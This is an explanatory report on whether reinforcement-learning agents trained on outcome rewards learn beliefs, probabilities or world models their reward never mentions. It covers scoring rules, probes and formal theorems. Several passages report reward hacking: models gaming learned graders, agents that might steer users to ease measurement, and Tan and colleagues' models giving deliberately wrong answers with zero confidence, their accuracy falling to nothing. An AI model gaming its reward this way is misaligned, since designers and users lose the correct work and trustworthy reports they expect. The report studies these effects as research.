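# Rewarding outcomes and not accuracy: whether agents learn quantities their reward never mentions

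## Outcome rewards and the quantities they leave out

Reinforcement learning methods train a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase its expected total reward. The agent may be a robot, a program that plays a game, or a language model that writes out a solution to a mathematics problem and receives a reward if the final answer is right.

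In all of these cases the reward is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on what happens in the task and not on the agent's beliefs or estimates. An accuracy reward depends on how close a stated belief or estimate is to the truth. For example, a forecaster works under an accuracy reward if her bonus depends on how well her stated chance of rain fits the weather that follows. A farmer who lives off his harvest works under an outcome reward. Knowing the chance of rain would help him earn more, but nobody pays him for estimating it, so for him it is an unrewarded quantity.

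An agent's reward can leave out many kinds of quantities, such as a map of a maze, the probability of a hidden fault or the agent's own chance of success. Whether an agent trained on outcomes learns these quantities anyway is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one. Terms vary between papers. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) uses "accuracy reward" for a check that a language model's final answer is correct. In this report, that is an outcome reward, because the task is to answer correctly and the model's confidence in its answer is not rewarded.

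A reward is immediate, while a value function also covers future rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the reward an agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards, and adds that many algorithms centre on estimating values accurately. An agent with an outcome reward may learn by predicting its future reward and correcting the prediction when the reward arrives. Training then checks the accuracy of that one estimate, which slightly blurs the distinction between rewarding outcomes and rewarding accuracy.

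Agents most need estimates under partial observability, when they cannot see the full state of their environment. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, give the example of a dog who has learned that a walk follows when her owner picks up the leash. If the owner keeps his car keys under the leash, picking it up may mean a walk or a drive, and the dog has to judge which from what came before. The standard solution is the belief state, the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. The agent starts from prior probabilities and updates them with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each state by the chance of the new observation in that state, then rescaling so that the total is one. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially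 observable environments*, explain that the best achievable future reward depends on the past only through the belief state, so an agent that keeps it can discard the rest of its history without reducing the reward it can achieve.

The belief state is sufficient, but an agent may not need all of it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls computing it exactly "wildly intractable". Hennig and colleagues point out that computing it requires knowledge of how the environment works, and that the belief state covers every hidden state, including those irrelevant to the task. For decision problems with partial observability (POMDPs), *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) reviews methods for agents that keep a different summary of the past, which they can update without a model of the environment.

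### A machine that may be faulty

Suppose a machine is faulty with probability 0.5, and a sensor gives independent readings, each right 80% of the time. A faulty machine sets off the alarm on 80% of readings, and a working machine on 20%. Each alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each non-alarm divides them by 4. An alarm and a non-alarm cancel out, so only the difference between their counts matters. If there have been d more alarms than non-alarms, the odds of a fault are 4^d to 1, and its probability is p = 4^d / (1 + 4^d).

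The agent can repair the machine or leave it alone. A repair costs c and pays 1 if there was a fault; leaving the machine alone costs nothing and pays nothing. The expected gain from a repair is p − c, and the best policy is to repair whenever p exceeds c. No probability enters the payment, which depends only on the repair and the fault. With a cost of 0.9 the figures are these:

| Lead of alarms, d | Odds of a fault | Probability of a fault | Expected gain from repair at c = 0.9 |
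|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 0.941 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 0.085 |

If the cost is always 0.9, an agent needs to know only whether d is at least 2, which is one bit, to choose perfectly. An agent that receives the readings one at a time has to keep a running count to work this out, but it can forget the count once the readings stop.

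Researchers measure imperfection as regret, which is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. Its value depends on what they count as the best possible. An agent that leaves the machine alone at d = 2 falls 0.041 short of the best policy based on the readings. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) instead compares the agent with one that sees the hidden state. That agent would repair only real faults, gaining 0.1 each time and 0.094 on average at d = 2. Compared with it, the agent that leaves the machine alone has a regret of 0.094. No policy based on the readings could avoid 0.053 of that regret, which comes from not seeing the hidden state.

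If the repair cost varies from machine to machine, one bit is no longer enough. A lead of one alarm justifies a repair at a cost of 0.7, but it takes a lead of two at 0.9 and three at 0.95. Varying the stakes this way makes an outcome reward act much like an accuracy reward. However, the agent still doesn't need to store a probability, because it can store the lead, d, and learn the smallest lead that justifies a repair at each cost. The lead is also easier to track than a probability, since the agent adds one for an alarm and subtracts one for a non-alarm without knowing how reliable the sensor is. If the sensor were right only 70% of the time, the agent could keep the same count, and the threshold at a cost of 0.9 would rise from 2 to 3.

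Trained networks sometimes split the computation in this way. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes earlier work that trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on constrained random walks. These networks first computed a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant from the past, as d does here, and only then computed a probability distribution. Someone who searched the early stage for a number between 0 and 1 could therefore miss the statistic.

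Whether an agent learns the probability also depends on how it is trained. An agent that learns by estimating the value of each action has to estimate p − c for a repair, which is the probability minus a constant when the cost is fixed. Its training pushes it to distinguish d = 2 from d = 3, because the expected gains are 0.041 and 0.085. Training that adjusts only an agent's choices doesn't push it to make this distinction, since repairing is the right choice at both leads. The two agents could therefore earn the same money while differing considerably in what they represent internally.

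### Three senses of having a quantity

Whether an agent "has" the probability of a fault depends on the test. The probability is recoverable from behaviour if an observer can calculate it from the agent's choices alone. It is decodable if a separate model can predict it from the agent's internal activity. It is used if changing the agent's internal representation of it changes the agent's choices in the same way a real change in the probability would.

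When costs vary, an outsider can replay the same readings at different costs and note where the agent stops repairing. An agent that repairs at 0.94 but declines at 0.95 is acting as if the probability lay between them. Even so, the probability may not be decodable from the agent's internal state. An agent could learn the cost first, work out how many more alarms than non-alarms it needs, then subtract one from that number for each alarm and add one for each non-alarm. If it repairs whenever the final count is zero or less, its choices are perfect at every cost, so an outsider can recover the probability from them. But the count is one both when d = 0 and the cost is 0.7, and when d = 2 and the cost is 0.95. The probabilities in these cases are 0.5 and 0.941, and if the agent keeps only the count, its internal state is the same in both.

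The usual tool for decoding is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. A linear probe, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, multiplies the activity by learned weights and adds a constant. High accuracy on new cases shows that the activity carries information about the quantity, but not that the network uses that information, a point that *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats as well established. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a survey of the method, records a common view that linear probes reveal features the network uses, while complex probes may infer features it does not use. The faulty machine shows that a linear probe can also find a quantity the network does not use. A network trained at a fixed cost of 0.9 might carry a copy of the raw readings, coded as +1 and −1, in a part that has no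 effect on its choice. A linear probe could read the lead d perfectly from this copy, because d is the sum of the readings, yet overwriting the copy would not change what the agent does.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked for a separation of this kind in a working system. Their agent, the open language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass a door and reach a goal on a grid drawn in text. Using the model's activity before it began to reason, probes identified with 100% accuracy whether it held the key and whether the door was open, in states that were not in the probes' training data. In three cases described in the paper, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but took that direction anyway.

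The researchers then edited the model's activity during its reasoning, at a site where a probe could predict fairly well how settled the choice of action was. An edit meant to produce a particular action produced it in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random edit of equal size. Replacing all the activity over a window of up to twelve tokens (the pieces of text the model processes) with activity from another decision led the model to choose that decision's action in at most 20.8% of cases. These results are weaker evidence that the model does not use the information than they may seem. The grid was in the prompt, so the high decodability is unsurprising. The probe at the edited site also measured how settled the choice was, while the edits were meant to change which action the model chose. Okcu and colleagues say that the failed edits do not show the information to be causally unused.

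A quantity can also be used without being recoverable from behaviour. For example, an agent might keep the full count d and compare it with 2, in a world where every repair costs 0.9. Changing its internal count from 3 to 1 would stop the repair, just as a real change in the readings would. But its choices reveal only whether d reached 2. To get the probability from this agent, an outsider would have to look inside it or test it with other costs, and we can't know how it would respond to costs it never met in training.

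### Why designers leave quantities out

Often nobody knows the true value to grade against. A mechanic who opens the machine can see whether it has a fault, but not whether the probability of a fault was 0.941. A proper scoring rule gets around this problem for probabilities. It scores a stated probability using only the outcome, and the expected score is highest when the stated probability is the true one. One such rule gives a score of 1 − (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there was none. But somebody must then open every machine to learn the outcome, including those the agent left alone.

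For other quantities, it can be hard even to say what a correct estimate would contain. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) describes a language-model agent that puts its beliefs about the state of a task into words. Its training began with belief annotations written by another language model. The agent averaged 79.3% across three tasks. Without supervision of its beliefs, it averaged 69.3%, below the 74.0% of a trained agent that chose actions without first stating beliefs. The paper still describes the 69.3% result as encouraging, because designers cannot always define which states are relevant to a task. The unsupervised version kept some rewards for its belief model, so the comparison is not a clean test of an outcome reward.

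Other designers could grade the intermediate quantities but prefer not to impose an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known case. DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for correct final answers and one for putting its reasoning inside set markers. It left the content of the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that patterns defined by humans might limit what the model could discover. During training, the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer and began to include checks of earlier steps, which neither reward required. The rewards score a confident wrong answer the same as a hesitant wrong one, so they do nothing to protect calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right.

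DeepSeek-AI also declined to use learned graders for reasoning tasks, having observed reward hacking in large-scale training, where models find ways to score well with such graders without doing what the designers wanted. Agents may game a graded report in the same way, which is a further reason to leave a quantity out of the reward. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that learned graders of reasoning steps can be biased, miscalibrated and open to the same exploitation, whereas a check of the final answer is hard to cheat as long as the checker is trustworthy. Even a scoring rule that rewards honest reports leaves some room for gaming. Under the rule above, an agent that states its true beliefs expects to score 0.75 on a machine at d = 0 and 0.985 on one at d = 3. If it can choose its machines, it will score best by choosing the obvious ones, whether or not they need its attention.

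An older argument about gaming runs in the opposite direction. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared language models that learned from final answers with models that learned from whole lines of reasoning. They worried that an agent rewarded for outcomes might tamper with how those outcomes are measured, for instance by steering users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, and argued that feedback on each action removes that incentive. A correct reasoning step differs from an accurate belief, but both come before the outcome, and an outcome reward does not score either of them.

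On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained on final answers got almost the same share wrong (23.5%) as a model trained to imitate human solutions (22.3%). But among problems with a correct answer, the first model had made a mistake in its reasoning in 19.8% of cases, and the second in 11.4%. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder mathematics and compared only the graders, leaving the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. A grader trained on human judgements of each step picked a correct solution from a hundred candidates for 72.9% of questions from recent science and mathematics exams, against 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers. The step-level judgements were expensive, about 800,000 labels in all, while a program could check the final answers.

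The 2022 experiments also contain an early case of a model learning a quantity it was not rewarded for. Uesato and colleagues trained one grader only to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions agreed with human labels of whether the steps were correct 85% of the time, but with the correctness of the final answer, its actual target, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to produce this effect deliberately. It rewards a model only for correct verdicts on whole solutions, with the aim of strengthening the step-by-step checking in the model's written reasoning. Its argument holds where the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the model cannot predict the outcome without the written reasoning.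 Mathematics nearly meets the first condition, because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues expected the effect to be weaker in other fields, where bad conduct along the way can improve the result that the reward measures.

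## What an outcome reward asks an agent to know

Only some errors in an agent's beliefs reduce its reward. Which ones do depends on the reward and the decisions the agent faces, so we can calculate this without knowing how the agent learns. The calculation compares the reward with a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected score for reporting the true probability.

The scoring rule for the faulty machine is one form of the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. In its usual form, the penalty is (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is the outcome, 1 or 0. If the true probability is p, a forecaster's expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Her forecast affects only the second term, which is the penalty for her error and is zero only when q equals p. Leonard Savage's *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities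 and Expectations* (1971) is the classic mathematical treatment of such rules.

Some natural measures of accuracy are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the absolute difference between q and x. A forecaster who believes 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 if she reported 0.8, but only 0.2 if she reported 1. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a stranger example, in which a ball is drawn from an urn holding one red, one green and one blue ball. A person who gives each colour a probability of zero is off by a total of 1 whichever ball is drawn, while a person who gives each colour the correct probability of one third is off by 4/3.

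### A ticket at a random price

Now suppose an agent is rewarded only for the money it makes. A ticket pays 1 if an event with probability p occurs. The ticket's price, c, is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the agent can buy or decline. An agent that acts as if the probability were q buys whenever c is below q.

A ticket bought at price c gains the agent p − c on average. Adding this up over all prices from 0 to q gives pq − q²/2, which equals p²/2 − (p − q)²/2. The first term is what an agent with the right belief would earn, so a wrong belief loses the agent half its squared error, even though the agent is rewarded only with money. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the agent earns 0.30 instead of 0.32. It misses the tickets priced between 0.6 and 0.8, which are a fifth of all tickets and would have earned it an average of 0.1 each.

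The match with the Brier score also holds for each outcome separately. If the event occurs (x = 1), the agent's earnings, averaged over prices, are q − q²/2. If it doesn't (x = 0), they are −q²/2. Both equal x/2 − (q − x)²/2, which is half the Brier score with its sign reversed, plus x/2, which the agent cannot influence. Levinstein uses a ticket that pays 2 at a price between 0 and 2, which doubles every figure and removes the factor of a half.

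The link between betting and scoring is old. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, Bruno de Finetti introduced the idea of coherent beliefs through an argument about gambling and a parallel argument about a quadratic score. He showed that both arguments lead to the same idea of coherence. Roughly, a person's beliefs are coherent if nobody can use them to sell that person a set of bets that is certain to lose.

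The result depends on the spread of prices. If the true probability is 0.8 and every ticket costs 0.5, an agent that believes 0.6 buys the same tickets as one that believes 0.8, so its error doesn't reduce its reward. The table gives the average reward lost from each of three wrong beliefs when the true probability is 0.8.

| Price of the ticket | Cost of acting on 0.4 | Cost of acting on 0.6 | Cost of acting on 0.9 |
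|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

Only the last row penalises all three errors. Random prices make the reward depend on more of the agent's belief, but a fixed price can penalise a particular error more heavily because the agent then makes the same mistake on every ticket.

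### From tickets to decisions in general

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved a theorem that covers far more than tickets. His method of comparing forecasters includes as special cases all proper scoring rules and all simple problems of choosing between two actions. Levinstein states a version of the theorem in terms of thresholds. If one action is better when an event occurs and the other is better when it doesn't, there is some probability c at which the agent should switch between them, as with the price of the ticket.

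We can give each threshold c a weight that combines how often the agent meets it with how much is at stake when it does. An agent that acts on q when the truth is p chooses wrongly only at thresholds between q and p, and each wrong choice adds the distance between p and c, multiplied by the weight, to the agent's loss. Every set of weights produces a proper scoring rule this way, and all proper scoring rules except some degenerate ones can be produced this way. If the weights are positive across the whole range, only the true probability gives the smallest loss. If they are zero over some interval, the agent can confuse any two probabilities within that interval without increasing its loss.

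In Levinstein's simplest example, only one probability threshold matters. Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her loss is 1 if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it at home, her loss is 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. She should take it when the chance of rain exceeds 2/5, so she does as well believing the chance is 0.45 as believing it is 0.95.

Equal weights everywhere give the Brier score. Weights of 1/(c(1 − c)), which are largest near 0 and 1, give the logarithmic score, a penalty of −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Suppose one agent acts on a probability of 0.0001 when the truth is 0.01, and another acts on 0.50 when the truth is 0.51. The Brier score penalizes the two errors almost equally, but the logarithmic score penalizes the first about 180 times as much as the second. Levinstein thinks the logarithmic score roughly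 suits his belief about whether his house will burn down, since a chance of 0.01 would justify an expensive insurance policy and a chance of 0.0001 would not. But he doubts that any decision of his will depend on whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million, so even this score rewards more precision than he needs.

Some philosophers hold that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good as beliefs. Their arguments work only if the measure of accuracy is a proper scoring rule, but they have had trouble explaining why it can't be the plain distance between a belief and the truth. Levinstein answers that a practical person who doesn't yet know which decisions she will face should value her beliefs by their expected consequences, and the theorem guarantees that this valuation is a proper scoring rule. By the same reasoning, if an agent rewarded for outcomes faces sufficiently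 varied decisions, its reward is equivalent to a reward for accuracy about the probability on which those decisions depend.

That probability may not be the one an observer has in mind. Levinstein notes that someone who would take an umbrella in either rain or snow is betting on "rain or snow". However much she minds carrying the umbrella or getting wet, she needs only the probability that it will rain or snow. An agent could make this decision perfectly at every threshold and have no idea whether to expect rain or snow.

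The theorem also needs assumptions about the agent. Levinstein assumes that neither the agent's choice nor its beliefs affect whether the event occurs, and that the agent maximises expected utility. If the stakes are in money, the agent must also be risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average earnings. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), a review of ways to obtain probabilities from experts, requires this for honest reports under the logarithmic score, and adds that choosing a rule that reflects an expert's attitude to risk is hard in practice. For example, suppose an expert receives 1 − (q − x)² and her satisfaction grows with the square root of her pay. If she believes the probability is 0.8, her best report is about 0.74, because a lower report raises her pay in the worst case, when the event doesn't occur. Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so this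 is mainly a problem with people.

### Points for answers

The same calculation applies to language models that answer questions. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. An answer with a 1% chance of being right is then worth 0.01 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such a scheme, whatever the model believes. They point out that a model that always guesses when unsure scores higher than a similar one that always signals its uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

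To earn the most points, a model has to identify the most likely of its candidate answers, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely that answer is. If one model gives its best candidate a probability of 0.4 and another gives the same candidate 0.98, both will write the same answer and get the same point.

A penalty for errors changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t, then giving one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining, and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, an answer earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 at 0.9.

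This is the same bet as the ticket, on a different scale. If we multiply all the points by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which is equivalent to buying a ticket for t that pays 1 if the answer is right. As with the tickets, the thresholds must vary before the model needs the exact probability that its answer is right.

The model also has to know the threshold, and Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each question to state it. Otherwise, they argue, no single model can be best at every threshold unless it is always right, because higher thresholds favour more cautious models. They concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does in practice, which varies with the user and the application, but argue that stating a somewhat arbitrary threshold at least makes the grading objective.

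A designer can also ask for a confidence directly. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, study models that give an answer and a confidence in it. One family of rewards is a weighted sum, over all thresholds, of the points the model would earn by answering when the threshold is below its stated confidence and abstaining when it is above. They prove that stating the true chance of being right is always an optimal policy under these rewards, and the only one if every weight is positive. If the weight at threshold t is 2(1 − t), the reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. Unlike a pure scoring rule, these rewards also give the model an incentive to be right more often.

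### An adviser paid by results

In the ticket game the agent's choice doesn't affect the event. Most reinforcement learning agents do affect what happens, and they see only the result of the action they took. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a firm asks an expert which project to choose, follows the advice and sees only how that project turns out.

Paying such an expert for accurate forecasts can reward him for recommending a bad project. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a form of the Brier score that pays an honest expert 1 for a certain outcome and 1/m on average for m equally likely ones. Suppose the best project has four equally likely outcomes and another project is certain to fail. The expert expects 0.25 if he recommends the best project, and 1 if he recommends the failing project and predicts its failure. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026)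 attributes this problem to the advice affecting what the firm can observe. If the firm can learn the relevant facts whichever project it chooses, it can pay the expert what his recommendation would have been worth, whether or not it followed the advice.

Paying an expert a fixed share of the firm's gains removes the bad incentive, because he then wants the firm to choose the project with the highest expected value and recommends it. But almost all his other beliefs go unreported. If he thinks the best project is worth 10, his income is the same whether he thinks the runner-up is worth 9 or 1, and he gains nothing by telling the firm which.

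Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the firm can improve on this only slightly. If the payment never gives the expert a reason to recommend a worse project, the only other thing it can reward is an honest report of the recommended project's expected value. It cannot also reward him for honestly reporting the variance or the probability of a particular outcome, because extra pay for predicting these would make easily predicted projects more attractive to him.

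To learn the expected value, the firm can offer its shares at a range of prices. In the simplest version, the price starts at zero and rises steadily with each further slice of a share. The expert buys until the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth, so where he stops reveals his estimate. If the project's expected value is v and he buys as if it were w, his average profit is vw − w²/2, or v²/2 − (v − w)²/2. This is the ticket formula with a value in place of a probability. As long as values are positive, the first term grows with v, so the expert still wants the best project and has reason to advise honestly.

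An agent that acts for itself and keeps its whole reward needs to rank its actions correctly by expected reward, or at least identify the best one. This may take a great deal of knowledge if the ranking depends on many probabilities, but the agent doesn't need to know each probability separately or how much better the best action is than the others. If it also has to decide how much to stake on its chosen action, that action's expected value also matters.

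The firm can learn more if it acts partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting predictions and recommendations for decision making*, study a firm that gives every action some chance of being chosen. As Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the scheme, the expert forecasts the outcome of each action, and the firm scores his forecast for the one it took, dividing the score by the probability of taking it. An action with a 1% chance is rarely taken, but when it is, the score for its forecast is multiplied by 100, so every forecast matters equally on average. This elicits the whole range of predictions for all the actions. However, the firm must sometimes take an action it believes to be inferior, and make or demand very large payments when it does.

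An expert who cares which decision a firm makes can gain by misreporting his beliefs to bring about the one he prefers. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules that take this stake into account. The same conflict could arise if a designer added an accuracy reward for an agent whose outcome reward depends on how people respond to its reports.

So far the expert's knowledge has been free. Suppose an investigation would raise the expected value of the firm's choice by 100 and cost the expert 20. With a 10% share, he expects to gain only 10, so he doesn't investigate, although the firm would want him to. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, look for the best payment when the firm never finds out what information was available or what it cost. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026)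 addresses the similar problem of finding scoring rules for forecasts that limit payments but still make costly information worth acquiring.

An agent that keeps its whole reward avoids the problem of a small share, but it too will pay for information only if the information might change its decisions. Suppose it starts from a probability of 0.5 and can buy a sensor reading that is equally likely to move the probability to 0.8 or 0.2. If every ticket costs 0.5, the reading is worth 0.15, because the agent can buy a ticket when the probability is 0.8 and decline when it is 0.2. If prices are random, the reading is worth 0.045. If every ticket costs 0.9, the reading is worth nothing, because the agent wouldn't buy a ticket after either result.

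### What would pay and what training finds

These calculations show which beliefs would increase an agent's reward, but not that training will produce them, because training only adjusts the agent in response to the rewards of the behaviour it tries. An agent may never try the better behaviour, or may be unable to compute the quantity it requires. Training can also change something that has no effect on the reward. A reward for correctness alone is the same whatever confidence a model states, yet the models that Tan and colleagues trained on it became overconfident.

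Their experiments include a more direct test, with rewards that encourage deliberately wrong answers. Under a pure Brier score, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Training led to this behavior on every dataset they tried, and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5, a small open language model, fell almost to zero.

Another reward gave one point for a right answer and deducted twice the Brier penalty. A model that has a chance p of being right, and reports p as its confidence, earns an average of p(2p − 1) points, which is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.4 it loses 0.08 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence near zero loses almost nothing. The table compares the accuracy of the same model after training on this reward and after training on correctness alone. BigMath and DeepMath are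 sets of mathematics problems, and HotpotQA-Modified is a set of questions about texts, with some of the sources removed by the researchers.

| Questions | Accuracy, trained on correctness alone | Accuracy, trained with the doubled Brier charge |
|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.9% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, easy | 62.7% | 53.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified, hard | 21.0% | 9.6% |
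| DeepMath, easy | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 0.0% |

On DeepMath the model gave up altogether. On HotpotQA-Modified it gave up more often on the hard questions, as expected from the incentive. On BigMath its behaviour barely changed, although an average accuracy of 32% on the hard questions means that its chance of being right was below one half on at least a third of them. One possible reason is that giving up on every question would have lost it a lot of reward on BigMath, where it could answer nearly all the easy ones. To increase its reward, it would have had to identify the questions it was likely to get wrong and give up only on those. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when a model will exploit such an incentive to future work.

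## Theorems for agents that see the whole state

An agent may never learn something during training that would increase its reward. But if an agent already performs well, its performance may require certain knowledge, and several theorems establish what that knowledge is. The theorems in this section concern agents that see the full state of their environment. These agents don't need to infer the current state, but they may not know where their actions lead. A world model approximates the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another.

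The best-known early result is the "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpret that policy as a model because it matches an action to each state. This result is much weaker than the claim people often take the theorem to prove, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) give an even weaker reading, in which the theorem proves only that some optimal controller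 is deterministic.

On either reading, a constant policy can satisfy the theorem. If repairs to the faulty machine were free, for example, the best policy would be to repair it every time. That policy is deterministic and optimal, but it is the same in every state, so nobody could work out from it how likely a fault was. We can learn more about an agent's knowledge from its competence if the agent has to change its behaviour to stay competent when its goals or environment change.

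### Goals that reveal a probability

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives a goal and then acts. Its environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine these in a fixed order, and the number of parts is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either fix a faulty machine, which takes a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, it has to compare the chance that the repair succeeds with the chance of finding the engineer.

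The theorem assumes that the agent has a failure rate of at most δ, meaning that on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, if the best agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

Suppose an observer wants to know P, the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. She can give the agent a goal with two branches, both of which require it to take action a in state s 50 times. In the first branch, the agent starts by taking action a, and it succeeds if at most k of the 50 tries lead to s′. In the second, it starts with a different action, b, and succeeds if more than k tries lead to s′. The agent's first action therefore shows which branch it has chosen.

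She repeats the question with increasing values of k. The better branch is "more than k" when k is low and "at most k" when k is high. An optimal agent switches when k reaches the median number of successes, which is close to 50P. If it switches at 25, P must be close to 0.5. Here k plays the same role as the ticket price in the previous section.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its failure rate limits how far off the switch can be. If P is 0.5 and k is 24, the better branch succeeds with probability 0.556 and the worse one with probability 0.444, only 80% as high. A failure rate of 0.1 rules out choosing the worse branch, so the agent has to switch at exactly 25. An observer who knew the failure rate could then infer that P is between about 0.485 and 0.515.

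Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Each try adds two parts to the goal and the opening action adds one, so a goal with 50 tries has depth 101. The table gives the bound for a few cases.

| Probability, P | Failure rate, δ | Goal depth, n | Number of tries | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 50 | 0.075 |
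| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 500 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 50 | 0.015 |

The bound in the first row is about five times the error of 0.015 in the example above, because the formula has to hold for every combination of P, δ and n. For small failure rates and deep goals, Richens and colleagues prove a tighter bound, which shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. In the third row, the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but its choices still determine P fairly closely because the goals are very deep.

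In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability. When P is 0.01, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 tries leads to s′, so even an optimal agent will choose "at most k" every time, as it would if the transition were impossible. An agent can therefore be competent at these goals without distinguishing rare events from impossible ones.

For each transition, the proof uses only about one goal per value of k, rather than every goal up to depth n. But an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, so at 50 tries each the agent would still have to be competent at about 100,000 goals. Designers are unlikely to train an agent on counting tasks like these, although Richens and colleagues think other sets of simple tasks would probably also work.

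### Immediate goals, and what the recovered model is

A second theorem in the same paper covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, meaning goals that depend only on the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without a world model, and that nobody can narrow down any transition probability from its policy. An observer who sees the agent choose one action over another can't rule out that all actions have the same effects. If they do, every choice is optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so the agent's choices are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1.

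This result depends on the kind of goal the agent has. A ticket buyer facing random prices also looks only one step ahead, but needs to know the probability in order to compare it with each price. A goal that the agent either achieves or fails has no such amount to compare the probability with. In the deeper goals, k serves that purpose.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results in each state. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then used a simplified version of the method to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With 500 steps, the average error was 0.171 using goals of depth 10 and 0.155 using goals of depth 600. With 10,000 steps, the corresponding errors were 0.066 and 0.031. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so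 the theorem guaranteed nothing about them, but the method still worked fairly well.

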